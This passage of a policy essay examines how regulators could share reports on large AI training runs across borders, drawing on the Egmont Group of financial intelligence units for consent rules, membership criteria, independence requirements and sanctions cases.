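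Export control is the hardest case. Export-control offices exist to find unlicensed chips, and a government that had spent years on chip controls would see no reason to ignore them when they appeared in a report. Some governments might join only if they could use the reports in this way. But if a report could lead to an embargo, A's companies would have a reason to misreport their hardware, and the controls might be aimed at A itself. Honest filing matters more because the whole network depends on it. Export control is therefore better left off the common list, though a provider could consent to it in a particular case, and allies that apply the same controls could agree among themselves to allow it.

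European law already favours using shared information only for narrow purposes. A European regulator bound by the AI Act's deletion rule could more easily send its reports to a network that also promised to delete them once they had served their purpose.

### Rewriting the grounds for refusal

Egmont's four grounds all assume a criminal investigation and a bank customer, so none of them could be copied unchanged.

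| Ground in Principle 32 | Difficulty with training-run reports | A possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The use falls outside the provider's laundering laws | Those laws do not apply | The use falls outside the network's list of purposes |
| It could impair a criminal investigation | Most inquiries will involve no crime | It could impair a criminal investigation or a regulator's open inquiry |
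| It is clearly disproportionate to the interests of a person, a company or the state | Almost every report touches a company's commercial interests and a state's strategic ones | It would reveal trade secrets beyond the owner, size and dates of the run |
| It conflicts with fundamental principles of national law | An ordinary secrecy law may bind the regulator without being "fundamental" | It conflicts with those principles, or with a secrecy law that the provider declared on joining |

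A laboratory that reports a training run discloses trade secrets, such as its schedule, and would itself be harmed if the report leaked, whereas a bank that reports a customer risks little of its own. The consent rule gives the laboratory limited protection because the decision belongs to A's regulator. A might agree to let B's industry ministry see the report in return for a favour in some other negotiation.

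One remedy would be for A's regulator to tell the laboratory whenever B asked for a new use of its report, and to give the laboratory, say, ten working days to object. FIUs cannot do this because they have to keep their reports secret from the customer, who might otherwise move the money or destroy documents, but a laboratory already knows about a report it filed itself. The extra step would delay B's requests, and laboratories would probably object routinely. The regulator would also need to skip the step when it suspected that the laboratory was hiding a run, or when the report came from a compute provider and the customer didn't know of it.

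An agency that receives a report should have to protect it as well as the sending agency would. FATF's rule asks an agency to protect foreign information as it protects similar domestic information. Principle 39 of the Egmont Group's text instead refers to the protection given to information "obtained by the FIU receiving the request", which, read literally, means the standard of the agency providing the information. This may just be clumsy drafting, but it would be the better rule for trade secrets, because a country with weak commercial secrecy could not lower the protection of other countries' reports.

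State secrecy is harder to accommodate. Some large training runs will be for armed forces or intelligence services, and A's regulator may be forbidden even to confirm that they exist. Requiring members to explain a refusal is sensible among FIUs, but if A refused consent "for reasons of defence", B would learn that the laboratory is working for the military. The network could accept refusals without reasons, but members would soon use them in ordinary commercial disputes. It could instead exclude military runs, but a laboratory could then escape scrutiny by having a defence ministry sponsor its work. Exclusion at least has limits that every member knows, and governments probably wouldn't accept anything else.

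Reciprocity would also be weaker, because almost every FIU both requests and provides information, while most large training runs belong to American developers. The United States would mostly be giving consent and other members mostly asking for it, and a country with no large laboratories would have little to withhold in return. A written list of purposes and grounds would matter more because the threat of retaliation would be weaker.

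### Ten contributors and one finding

All of this concerns one provider and one recipient. Pooling changes the arithmetic. Suppose that ten countries have placed reports in a common store, and that software adding them up finds a company with a large total. A regulator wants to give the finding to an authority outside the network. The finding draws on all ten countries' reports, so under a strict consent rule all ten have to agree. If each agrees with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is

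0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

Each country says yes nineteen times in twenty, and the network still loses two findings in five.

| Contributors to the finding | All agree, if each does with probability 0.95 | All agree, if each does with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

For all ten contributors to agree 95 per cent of the time, each would have to agree about 99.5 per cent of the time. This assumes that they decide independently, but real refusals would tend to cluster, since all ten would refuse if a particular company or recipient worried them all. If each agreed 95 per cent of the time and all ten always gave the same answer, the network would lose only one finding in twenty. Ten contributors who each agree 95 per cent of the time would therefore probably all agree between 60 and 95 per cent of the time.

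The risk of delay also grows with the number of regulators, because the finding is held up until the last one answers. If each of ten regulators independently has a 90 per cent chance of answering within six weeks, the chance that all ten do so is about 35 per cent.

When countries pool their reports, the network needs each country's consent before it calculates a total, because removing a country that objects later can reveal its figure. In the earlier invented case, Canada, Norway and Malaysia each held a report of 8 × 10^25 operations on the same owner. Suppose the network announces a total of 2.4 × 10^26, Norway then objects, and the network issues a corrected total of 1.6 × 10^26. Anyone can subtract the second total from the first and learn Norway's figure.

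It is also unclear who would have the right to object to sharing a total. The Egmont Group's glossary defines a "third agency rule", under which recipients may not pass information to outsiders without the consent of the unit that "controls or owns" it. The rule works for a reply from Cyprus, because one unit owns the information. A sum of ten countries' figures has no single owner, and one could argue either that all ten own it or that none does.

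FIUs have faced a similar problem. In two pilot projects, in 2016 and 2018, groups of EU units analysed cross-border cases together. According to EU Monitor, the operational results were positive, but the difficulties included national confidentiality rules that restricted what some participants could share. The Egmont Group's guidance encourages units that find a link to a third country to bring it in, though only with consent. By 2022 a working group was drafting a template for agreements among several units. The pilots involved only a few agencies working on chosen cases, whereas a standing pool would raise the same problem with every finding.

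### Three remedies and their costs

Assumed consent could be extended to the pool. Each contributor would have a fixed time to object, perhaps ten working days, and silence would count as agreement. Under Egmont's rule, the asker knows that nobody has objected when the reply arrives. A pool has no replies, so it would need a deadline instead. How much this helped would depend on why countries fail to agree. If four of the five percentage points in the example came from unanswered messages and one from refusals, the chance of unanimous agreement would rise from 60 to 90 per cent. If all five came from refusals, it would stay at 60. The risk would fall on small regulators. An office with three staff, one of them on leave, could miss a request and so release a laboratory's schedule by default, and offices that feared this would object to everything.

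Contributors could also consent in advance, by category. On joining, each would agree to let certain recipients, such as other members' compute regulators, receive certain fields, such as the owner, size and dates of a run, for the purposes on the list. Within those limits nobody would have to ask, and the 60 per cent problem would disappear. There is a precedent in finance among bank supervisors, though not among FIUs. Under the note to Recommendation 40, in CFATF's copy, a supervisor needs prior authorisation to pass on or use what a foreign supervisor told it, but "deemed prior authorisation" under a multilateral memorandum is enough. Supervisors are arguably the closer model, because they oversee licensed companies that have done nothing wrong, as compute regulators would.

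Under the same provision, a supervisor that is required by domestic law to disclose information may do so without authorisation, but should promptly inform the authority that provided it. Compute regulators would need a similar rule for cases where a parliament or defence ministry has the legal power to demand files. Ideally, each member would declare such laws before anyone sent it a report.

Consent by category is slow to negotiate, and each country will want narrow categories. The final list would probably be only as broad as the most cautious important member would accept. Nobody can foresee every case, so unusual requests would still go to all ten contributors individually. A country that regretted its agreement could withdraw it for later reports, but it could not take back totals that others had already seen. A government that distrusted one member might give the pool vague or late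 reports instead of objecting openly.

The third remedy is to release only totals. The store would tell members that a named owner had passed the agreed limit, and each country's report would stay closed until that country consented to open it. This requires the least trust at the start, and the consent rule would then apply to one provider at a time, as it does in the Egmont Group. But totals are still sensitive. B's military planners may care more about the size of a laboratory's next model than about which site it uses, and they could learn that size from the total. If there are only two contributors, each can also subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

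The store could reveal less by answering only yes or no when asked whether an owner had passed the limit. The limit would have to be fixed, since a member that could choose it might ask about 10^26, then 2 × 10^26, then 3 × 10^26, and so estimate the owner's total. Regulators would also find it harder to spot mistakes. A "yes" would not show that one country had counted the same run twice, and a regulator would then write to a company that had done nothing unusual.

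The remedies work best together. Members could agree in advance to let one another's compute regulators use the short notices, but only for the listed purposes. The usual rule of asking first would still apply to the fuller reports and to any use by an export-control office. Members could also rule out any use for military planning or industrial policy from the start, so that no regulator had to risk offending an ally by refusing a request.

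Under this arrangement, B's regulator would learn of the 1.2 × 10^26 operations automatically but would have to ask for the address. Country A would still rely on B's officials not to mention the figure to colleagues. If B adopted a storage rule like Principle 41 and let A inspect a log of who had opened each notice, A could detect some lapses, but not an official who read the notice for a good reason and talked about it afterwards.

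## Which agencies may join, and would a compute regulator qualify?

An agency may join the Egmont Group if it is a working FIU that can lawfully exchange information with every other member. Since November 2025 the definition of an FIU has included 18 requirements on independence. If compute regulators adopted an equivalent test and read it literally, it would exclude every authority that holds reports on training runs or might one day hold them. Some of these failures would be due only to the wording of the test, but others would give a foreign regulator good reason not to send the authority any reports.

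### From application to acceptance

The Egmont Group's charter requires an applicant to meet the definition of an FIU, have "full operational status", and be willing and legally able to exchange information with all its counterparts. Under the last condition, an applicant can't choose its partners in advance, so a unit whose national law let it share information with allies but not with rivals would fail.

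The Egmont Group admits new members in eight steps. The applicant unit first sends an expression of interest, with English translations of its laws. The Group's Membership, Support and Compliance Working Group then finds sponsors, which are existing members that guide the unit through the process. The sponsors monitor and advise the unit for as long as they think necessary, then visit it to confirm its legal and operational status. They put their conclusion in a report that the applicant may not see. The working group can't recommend a unit to the Heads of FIU at the session where it first considers the application, which gives members time to raise doubts. Once the Heads accept a unit, it commits in writing to the charter and becomes a member. It then receives its bill and instructions for connecting to the secure network.

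One weakness is that the sponsors both coach and examine the applicant. The working group can question their findings, but it relies heavily on what they saw during the visit.

Madagascar's unit, SAMIFIN, completed the last steps to membership in 2026, sponsored by the units of Angola, Malawi and Namibia. According to SAMIFIN's *Egmont Group* (2026), the sponsors presented their evaluation at a meeting in Arusha, Tanzania, in January. The working group concluded that the unit met the key criteria, particularly on independence, legal framework and operational capacity, and the Heads accepted it in July. According to the Egmont Group's *2026 Egmont WG/RG Meetings, Arusha, Tanzania* (2026), the working group discussed four applications that week, found that three met every criterion and deferred the fourth. The Heads admitted four units in July, so the fourth applicant presumably satisfied the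 group by then.

Joining the Egmont Group can take years. Training slides from StAR, the asset recovery initiative of the World Bank and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, classify a candidate as "short term" if it is likely to become a member within two years and "long term" if it needs four or more. Sierra Leone's unit joined in 2025, eight years after it first applied, according to The Calabash Newspaper's *FIA Joins Egmont Group, Elevating Sierra Leone’s capability to Fight Financial Crime*. An applicant may need a new law and new staff before its sponsors can recommend it, and a compute regulator starting from nothing would need both.

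Members must also tell the Secretariat about significant changes to their structure or mandate. The working group then checks that they still qualify, according to the Egmont Group's *Membership, Support, and Compliance Working Group (MSCWG)*. A compute network would have a strong need for this rule, because an agency could qualify and soon afterwards have nothing to exchange. The American government created a duty to report training runs and abolished it within 15 months.

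### Police units, ministries and prosecutors

Egmont Group members can be different kinds of agency. Most of the 139 units in its 2025 survey were administrative, but others were police or judicial bodies, and 17 were hybrids, most often combining the administrative and police models. Some 22 of the 139 also investigate or prosecute crimes.

An administrative unit in a finance ministry can share information with a unit in a police force. The charter acknowledges that the nature of the units, as well as legal restrictions, may hinder exchange. A ministry may hesitate to send a lead to an office that could use it to arrest someone. But every unit is its country's central recipient of suspicious transaction reports (STRs), and that shared function has been enough for them to work together.

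A compute network could copy this part of the design almost unchanged. It could admit a ministry, an arm of the European Commission and an office inside a banking supervisor, as long as each was the central recipient of training-run reports in its jurisdiction. But most of these bodies receive no such reports, so they would not qualify.

### Why independence matters to a foreign partner

When a financial intelligence unit asks a foreign unit for information, it reveals a suspicion. Suppose a Polish analyst asks about a company owned by the brother of the minister who oversees the foreign unit. If the minister can read the unit's mail, he could warn his brother about the inquiry. If he can't read it but can dismiss the unit's director, the director may leave the brother's name out of the reply. Poland would probably never find out in either case, so it has to decide whether it trusts the unit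 before sending a request.

For years the Group gave only guidance on independence. In July 2025 the Heads made it a core requirement, according to the Egmont Group's *2025 Egmont Plenary, Luxembourg* (2025). The 18 requirements now form an appendix to the charter, revised that November, and are as binding as the definition of an FIU. They go much further than FATF's standard, which allows a unit to sit inside another authority as long as its core functions are distinct.

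The appendix begins with the unit's control over its own work. The unit must decide for itself what to analyse, which data to use, when to close a case, who receives the results and in what format. It must also decide which requests to answer and how, and be able to obtain information without a third party's help. A unit that needs the police to clear its replies to foreign requests, as many in the EU once did, would seem to fail this requirement.

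A unit inside a larger body must have its own servers, its own document management and premises that only its staff can enter. Nobody may reassign its staff without the consent of the unit's head. The unit must also keep its information from its parent agency, so an official in the same ministry who works on trade or tax should have no more access than someone outside the ministry.

A financial intelligence unit's staff should be safe from criminal prosecution and civil suits when they act in good faith, because otherwise people could use litigation to obstruct the unit. An analyst who could be personally sued by a rich suspect has a reason not to investigate that suspect. AI laboratories could also sue, so a compute regulator's staff would need the same protection if they passed a company's figures abroad.

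The process for choosing the unit's head must be apolitical, timely and based on merit, and dismissal must rest on documented poor performance or breach of duty. The unit's funding must be free of undue political, government or industry influence. The unit also decides when and where its staff travel. Otherwise, a ministry could keep a troublesome unit away from foreign colleagues by refusing to pay air fares. But the unit must account for its activities and be open about its funding, since an agency with secret files and no oversight would itself be dangerous.

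Under the last of the 18 requirements, evaluators must look at practice as well as structure, because an office with its own server room can still do what the minister wants.

Until 30 November 2028, the Group will not review or sanction existing members over the new provisions if they can show that they are trying to comply, and the Egmont Committee can grant extensions. The footnote that creates this grace period mentions only existing members, so newcomers apparently have to comply from the start. In January 2026 the Group was still writing guidance on what compliance means, so it's hard to say how many of the 186 members would pass, though a three-year delay suggests that many would not.

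### Four candidates

An equivalent test for compute regulators would cover whether the agency is its jurisdiction's central recipient of training-run reports, whether it can lawfully send them abroad, and who else can see or influence what it does.

| | European Commission (AI Office) | US Commerce Department | California (Office of Emergency Services) | China (Cyberspace Administration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
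| Receives reports on training runs | Yes | Not since January 2025 | No; incidents and risk summaries | No; filings begin at public release |
| May send them abroad | Yes, under confidentiality arrangements | The 2024 proposal had no provision for it | The law lists no foreign recipient | No known arrangement |
| Separate from other uses | Partly | No | No | No |
| Free of political direction | From member states, but not from the Commission | No | No | No |

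The EU's AI Office comes closest to qualifying, since it already holds notices of compute and may lawfully share them abroad. But Egmont uses FATF's definition, which begins with what "countries" should do and requires a "national centre". The office does not meet that definition because the EU is not a country.

It doesn't matter that the AI Office is not a national agency, because no national authority in the EU receives the notices, so no other body could take its place. The solution is to write "jurisdiction" where Egmont's definition has "national". Egmont already includes units from Hong Kong and Jersey, which are not states.

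Egmont's treatment of the EU would be a poor model for a compute network. In 2025 the Egmont Group thanked the European Commission among its observers and international partners. Under the charter, observers may attend open sessions and propose projects but have no part in decisions. This makes sense for money laundering, because the 27 national units hold the STRs. In a compute network, the Commission alone would hold the EU's notices, but as an observer it would have no part in decisions.

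Independence is a more serious question for the AI Office. The EU's treaties forbid the Commission to take instructions from any government, and its officials have immunity for official acts, which meets the requirement on staff protection. But the office is part of the Commission, which also promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade agreements. A developer in California might reasonably worry that officials who support its European competitors could learn the size of its next model. The Commission could address most of this worry without creating a new agency, by keeping the notices on a separate system and publishing a rule on who may open it.

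The US Commerce Department does not currently meet the condition of being fully operational, because it has no reports to exchange. If a later administration revived the 2024 survey, the reports would probably go back to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also enforces export controls. If Malaysia's regulator then sent the Bureau a report listing 13,000 chips at a site near Kuala Lumpur, the official who read it might also decide whether those chips needed a licence, and even a scrupulous official could not forget what it contained.

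This failure matters most, because foreign governments fear export control more than any other use of their reports. It would matter less for reports the Bureau sends abroad. American companies trained most of the known large models, so the Bureau would send more reports than it received, and a partner that only received reports would have little to lose from the Bureau's other duties. Such a partner would still want to know whether American officials could withhold a report for political reasons. The president chooses the Bureau's head with the Senate's approval, which falls well short of the apolitical process that Egmont now requires.

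The American government has solved a similar problem with FinCEN, its FIU. FinCEN belongs to the Treasury, which also enforces financial sanctions. Egmont's requirements allow this as long as the host department can't access the unit's files or reassign its staff. The Commerce Department could meet the same conditions by giving training-run reports to an office that has its own servers and staff and issues no export licences.

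American states face a different difficulty because the US Constitution bars them from making agreements with foreign powers unless Congress consents, although they do sign non-binding understandings with foreign governments. California would fail on legal capability, because its law lists no foreign recipient, and on separation, because its governor and other agencies may see the documents. New York's office will be part of a banking supervisor, which is an unusual place for AI policy but has experience with confidential files from regulated firms.

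None of this does much harm, because neither state collects reports on training runs. Observer status would probably suit them. The Egmont Group's observers must be governmental or intergovernmental, non-profit, and able to contribute to the Group's work, and the Group can grant them specific access to its secure network. On similar terms, California could attend meetings and, once state law allowed, discuss a particular developer with the AI Office, without receiving every other country's reports. If both states joined as full members while the federal government stayed out, the network would have two American members but receive no official information about most American runs.

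China's obvious candidate is the Cyberspace Administration, which receives filings when a company opens a service to the public. The industry ministry would be an alternative if China ever required reports on computing, but it promotes the industry it would be watching. The Cyberspace Administration is also an office of the Communist Party under another name. Political direction is part of its purpose, so separate servers could not satisfy Egmont's rule against undue political influence. Egmont also has no member from mainland China to serve as a precedent.

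A foreign regulator that sent a Chinese agency a full report, including the site's address, would have to assume that other parts of the Chinese state could read it. The risk with reports from China is that they would be incomplete. Even an unreliable report would be worth having, because it would commit the Chinese government to a figure that others could later contradict.

Egmont's condition that every member be able to exchange information with every other member is therefore the hardest one for compute regulators to copy. American law and policy might permit exchange with Japan and Britain but not with China, and Chinese law and policy might likewise rule out exchange with the United States. Under Egmont's rule, neither country's regulator could join a network that included the other's. Compute regulators could instead require each member to accept the common rules and to declare, on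 joining, which members it could not lawfully share reports with.

### The network of AI institutes

AI specialists from several governments already meet regularly. Their group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced the new name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and became the network's coordinator.

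The network brings together institutes in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). They met in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine learning conference, to discuss the science of testing AI systems. The EU and France both belong, so the network evidently admits a union alongside one of its member states.

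The network's work is scientific. UK AISI, its coordinator, describes the aim as building internationally recognised ways to measure and evaluate advanced AI. The coordinator helps guide work on shared methods, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The network has no power to make companies report or members reply. It doesn't appear to exchange companies' confidential filings, and few of its members would have any to exchange. UK AISI, for example, tests models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory power to demand a report.

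This group of institutes is an attractive starting point because its people know one another, and both the EU and the United States take part. But an institute that tests models by agreement depends on the developers' goodwill. If laboratories believed that whatever they showed the British institute might reach nine other governments as a regulatory report, they might show it less. Testing models and exchanging reports are better left to separate bodies, even if the same ministry funds both.

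The institutes could help with the narrower problem of defining what counts as training compute. Regulators need common rules on this before they can add up figures from several countries, and measurement is now the network's declared purpose. A common method for counting operations would be useful even if nobody founded a compute network.

### How many members could pass?

One could object that strict entry rules would leave the network with almost no members. No agency qualifies under a literal reading of Egmont's test. Even if the word "national" were changed and the independence requirement relaxed somewhat, only the AI Office would qualify, and it would have no other member to exchange reports with.

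Egmont's history supports the objection. The Group began with 13 units in 1995 and had more than 180 before it made the 18 requirements binding. If it had demanded separate servers and an apolitical director in 1995, it would probably have grown more slowly, and many members might not have reformed without foreign colleagues to cite as examples. Even in 2025, it gave members three years to comply. A compute network could likewise admit agencies first and raise its standards later.

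However, lenient admission at the start is safer for Egmont than it would be for a network that automatically sent short notices to every member. Each FIU decides case by case which requests to answer and what to disclose unprompted, so it can send little to a counterpart it distrusts. With automatic notices, one careless member could expose all of them.

Suppose that five well-run regulators each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year. The chance of at least one breach among them is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 per cent. If five weaker regulators join, each with a 5 per cent chance, the figure becomes

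1 − (0.99^5 × 0.95^5) ≈ 0.26.

Membership has doubled and the risk of a breach has risen about fivefold. These figures are invented, and they assume that breaches are independent accidents. If a minister routinely read the reports, a breach would be certain.

The network also needs fewer members than Egmont does. Money can pass through almost any country with a bank, but Epoch AI's list of very large models includes developers from only four countries. The number of members matters more for finding split runs, because the hardware may be in countries with no developer on that list. In the earlier example it was in Canada, Norway and Malaysia. A developer trying to avoid notice would also choose a country outside the network.

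A reasonable compromise is to require a few things at entry and phase in the rest. From the first day, each member should have the legal power to exchange reports and legal protection for its staff, decide for itself which requests to answer, and keep foreign reports on a system that trade, industry and export-control officials cannot open. Apolitical appointments and a separate building could be required a few years later, by a fixed deadline. Agencies that could not yet meet the entry conditions would exchange by request only, so each partner could judge what was safe to send. The drawback is that governments limited to exchange by request would have less reason to contribute, and China would probably be one of them.

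That may be unavoidable for now. The title of a Brookings briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), suggests that a membership committee would find little common ground. The absence of the United States would be the greater loss, because its companies train most of the largest models. Without it, the other members would depend on what those companies filed in Brussels and would hear nothing about a model that its developer never intended to offer in Europe.

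## What happens to a member that breaks the rules?

When a member breaks the rules, the Egmont Group usually offers help first. If that fails, the member has to carry out an action plan, and if the plan fails too, the Heads of FIU can impose anything from a warning to removal. Few cases get that far. Since adopting this procedure in 2014, the Group is known to have suspended three units, those of Nigeria, El Salvador and Russia. It has also cut the Vatican's and Colombia's units off from its secure network. Nigeria's parliament passed a new law about eight months after the suspension, which is the best evidence that the sanction can work. Russia changed nothing after its suspension. The best-known leak of bank reports came from the American unit, which received no public sanction.

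### How a case begins

Under the Egmont Group's *Support and Compliance Process* (2026), updated in June 2026, four "triggers" can open a case:

- **Formal complaint.** One member accuses another of breaking the charter or the Principles. The complaint needs supporting documents and must show that direct talks failed or were not feasible.
- **Significant change.** A member's legal powers, structure or mandate change. It should tell the Secretariat as early as possible, and no later than seven working days after the change takes effect.
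- **Weak evaluation.** FATF or one of its regional sister bodies gives the country a poor grade on its FIU or on international cooperation.
- **Neglected duties to the Group.** A member does not pay its annual contribution, does not complete the Group's census every two years, or fails to report a significant change.

For the first three, someone has to decide how serious the problem is. The Group has a table that gives a risk level for each of 68 requirements, mostly from the charter and the Principles. Forty are high risk, 17 are medium, 10 are low, and one is split between high and low.

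If the problem is low risk, the Group refers the member to its training bodies and closes the case. If it is medium risk, the Group first checks whether the member has already found a way around it. If not, the member gets support, and has to draw up an action plan only if the support fails or nobody can provide it. If the problem is high risk, the member must draw up an action plan straight away, and also gets support where it would help. The Group calls the support route the support pipeline and the action plan route the compliance pipeline.

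Some of the ratings are odd. Using foreign information beyond the agreed purpose is rated high risk, but failing to state a purpose is rated low risk, even though the consent rule depends on a stated purpose. Three of the high-risk requirements concern national law, such as whether the country has made money laundering a crime. An FIU cannot pass such a law, so the Group can sanction it for what its parliament has failed to do.

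If an evaluation gives a unit poor grades for effectiveness, rather than for legal compliance, the unit only receives support. A unit that has good laws but is slow to answer foreign units will therefore get training, while a unit with a defective statute may have to produce an action plan. The foreign units affected by the delays can still file a complaint.

### A complaint from start to finish

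Suppose the Polish unit in the earlier example gives the Cypriot reply to the Polish tax office without the Cypriot unit's permission. The Cypriot unit objects, the two directors can't settle the matter, and the Cypriot unit writes to the Executive Secretary. If the complaint is in order, it goes to the Regional Representatives, who are chosen by the members in each region. They look up the requirement at issue in the table. Misuse of foreign information is high risk, so they pass the case to the Membership, Support and Compliance Working Group.

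The working group's chair appoints an expert from another unit, who hears both sides and reports. If the group agrees that the Polish unit broke the rule, the Polish unit drafts an action plan with deadlines. It might promise to stop other agencies from seeing foreign replies and to retrain its analysts within a year. The group approves the plan and monitors it. If the unit refuses, can't commit to an acceptable plan or doesn't finish on time, the case goes to the Egmont Committee. The Committee can return it for another try or recommend a sanction to the Heads.

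The Regional Representatives have an awkward role. They can end a case by rating the breach as low risk, but they may already have mediated between the two units, and the Egmont Group's charter also makes them advocates for their region.

The procedure can also be slow. The working group regularly meets in January and July. If the Cypriots complain in February, the group might confirm the breach in July, approve a one-year plan the following January and find it unfinished a year later. The Heads could issue a warning of suspension that July and suspend the unit a year after that, nearly three and a half years after the complaint. Meetings between sessions would shorten the process, and the Committee can send a serious and uncontested breach directly to the Heads.

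The process is faster for unpaid contributions. The member gets reminders 30 and 60 days after the due date, and a 25 per cent surcharge after 90 days. If it has not paid a month later, the Committee recommends a measure, and after 15 months the Heads may remove the member.

### From a warning to removal

The Egmont Group lists seven measures, though the Heads may also choose others.

| Measure | What the member loses | What ends it |
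|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing | Immediate correction |
| Warning of suspension | Nothing yet | Concrete measures within one year |
| Ban from meetings | Meetings, except to defend itself | No fixed condition |
| Ban from training | The Group's courses | Full correction |
| Suspension of Egmont Secure Web (ESW) accounts | The secure network | Full correction |
| Suspension of membership | The network and all activities | Proof that the problem is solved |
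| Removal | Membership | No route back is set out |

Only the Heads can authorise these sanctions, and they do so by consensus. They typically warn a member of suspension when it has failed to carry out its first action plan. The member must then show within a year that it has taken concrete measures, though the Heads can extend the deadline if it has made substantial progress. A suspended member still has to pay its annual contribution. Removal is for the most serious cases, where the member has shown no ability or will to correct itself.

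The Heads also decide whether to make a sanction public. Some warnings may therefore have worked without anyone outside the Group hearing of them. A member may show the Group's findings to its own government, which can help a director persuade a minister to improve the law.

### Three ways to lose access to the network

Egmont can take three different measures against a member that breaks the rules, and all of them leave the unit's analysts unable to log in to the Egmont secure network. News reports often say a unit has been "suspended from Egmont" when it has only lost its connection to that network.

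The charter gives the Chair an emergency power to cut off a unit's access, after consulting the Egmont Committee, if evidence shows that the unit is a security threat to the Group. The Chair must immediately report the cutoff to the Heads, who are asked to confirm it. The cutoff protects the other members while they find out what happened. The Chair can use this power at any stage of a compliance case, and doing so does not affect the outcome of the case.

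The Heads can punish a unit by suspending its ESW accounts. The unit remains a member and can still attend meetings unless the Heads also ban it from them.

Suspension of membership is the third and broadest measure. A suspended unit cannot use the network or take part in the Group's activities until it has solved the problem.

None of these measures expressly forbids other members to deal with the unit through another secure channel, and they may do so under bilateral agreements. But they have little reason to answer its requests quickly. When the Egmont Group measured how well members responded, the definitions in its *Support and Compliance Process* (2015) did not count a request as valid if it came from a unit under one of these sanctions or one that the Heads had removed.

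### What has changed since 2015

The sanctions have hardly changed since 2015, but the ways of opening a case have. The 2015 rules had a fifth trigger, a statistical review of how members answered requests, based on figures they reported in the census. Members were expected to have fewer than 10 per cent of valid requests pending, take over 60 days on fewer than 5 per cent of replies, and give every valid request a positive response.

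A unit with 200 valid requests could thus have up to 19 pending. But it would miss the last benchmark if it refused a single request, even for a good reason, because the Egmont Group counted justified refusals as negative responses. The Group should have corrected that benchmark, but instead it dropped the whole review, which no longer appears in the November 2025 edition of its *Support and Compliance Process*. The Group now has no routine test of whether members answer one another's requests, and relies on outside evaluators or on a unit willing to complain about another unit.

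The three risk levels are new since 2015, and the June 2026 edition more than doubled the length of the risk table. Several of the added entries come from the new independence requirements. The procedure has also become more lenient in two ways. A poor grade for effectiveness can no longer lead to a compliance review. Members that had not paid after six months used to face suspension under a fixed rule, but the Heads now decide each case.

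### Before 2014: Bolivia and Switzerland

The Heads first set up a compliance process at their 2003 plenary in Australia. Bolivia's unit lost its place in 2007 because the country had not made terrorist financing a crime. Bolivia passed a law in 2011 and the unit returned in 2013.

In 2011 the Group threatened to suspend Switzerland's unit because Swiss law prevented it from sending foreign counterparts financial details such as account information. The Swiss parliament responded by changing the law with effect from November 2013, and the Group never suspended the unit. The change took more than two years, so a strict one-year limit would have been too short for an ordinary legislative process.

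### Nigeria, 2017–2018

In 2017 Nigeria's unit, the NFIU, was part of the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission (EFCC), the country's anti-corruption agency. That July, at their plenary in Macao, the heads of the member units suspended the NFIU by consensus. The Egmont Group (2017) cited the NFIU's "repeated failures" to address two concerns. One was the protection of confidential information, including details of suspicious transaction reports and information from foreign units. The other was the legal basis of the NFIU's independence from the EFCC.

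The Egmont Group didn't rank its two grounds for suspending the Nigerian unit, and Nigerian sources emphasized different ones. According to TheCable (2017), a Nigerian news site, the Group was reportedly worried about constant leaks of intelligence to the press. The EFCC's *Magu Inaugurates Committee to Reposition NFIU* describes the suspension as largely a matter of the unit's autonomy. The EFCC had reason to prefer that explanation, because it housed the unit and leaks would have embarrassed it.

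On 19 July 2017, two weeks after it began, Nigeria's Senate debated the suspension's "dire implications" and promised legislation, according to PLAC (2017), a group that follows Nigeria's parliament. Newspeak Online (2018) reported that parliament rushed the bill through the week before 11 March 2018, amid fears that the Group would expel Nigeria if it had no law by that date. Owoeye (2018) also described the Senate's vote as an attempt to avoid expulsion. The Group put off its decision until the September plenary in Sydney.

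Olowookere's *EGMONT Group Lifts Embargo on Nigeria* reports that the law moved the unit from the EFCC to the central bank. This separated it from the agency that investigated and prosecuted the cases, though it was still part of a larger institution. A parliamentary committee chairman told Realnews (*Egmont Group lifts suspension on Nigeria*, 2018) that the Group had then sent a fact-finding mission, which made an unscheduled visit to the unit's Abuja office that September and inspected its facilities.

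The Heads lifted the suspension on 26 September 2018, almost 15 months after imposing it. The Egmont Group (2018) said that changes to the law had addressed the issues. Omolaoye (2018) reported in *Nigeria back as an active member of Egmont Group* that the unit was back on the secure network by 2 October.

### El Salvador, from 2018

At the same Sydney meeting, the Heads suspended El Salvador's unit for "a continuous lack of compliance" with the principles on independence. The Egmont Group acknowledged that the unit had been trying to get the law changed, but a pending bill was not enough to prevent suspension, because the Heads concluded that the unit's independence could not be assured. They warned that further measures could follow in July 2019 if nothing improved.

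El Salvador's unit had rejoined by October 2023. The Group once excluded both this unit and Nigeria's from its secure network, but each has since gained a seat on the network's board.

### The Vatican, 2019–2020

On 1 October 2019, Vatican police investigating a property deal in London searched the offices of the Secretariat of State and of the Vatican's FIU, then called the AIF, and took away files. The FIU's files could include information from foreign units, which had not agreed to let prosecutors read it.

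The Group cut the AIF off the secure network on 13 November. The unit's president left that month, and his successor, Carmelo Barbagallo, agreed with the Vatican's prosecutor on how to treat such material. The Group restored access on 22 January 2020, ten weeks after cutting it off. The police had taken the files under a warrant, so the AIF had not chosen to disclose anything. But foreign units had to worry about who could now read their information, and cutting the connection at least stopped more of it from arriving.

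### Russia, 2022 to the present

Russia's unit, Rosfinmonitoring, had a good professional reputation in the Group. It won the prize for the best case in 2017, in the same week that the Heads suspended Nigeria. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and that December the Group barred the Russian unit from hosting meetings, attending them in person and holding leadership posts. The Chair at the time, Xolisile Khanyile of South Africa, said that the war had damaged trust among members and harmed Ukraine's unit.

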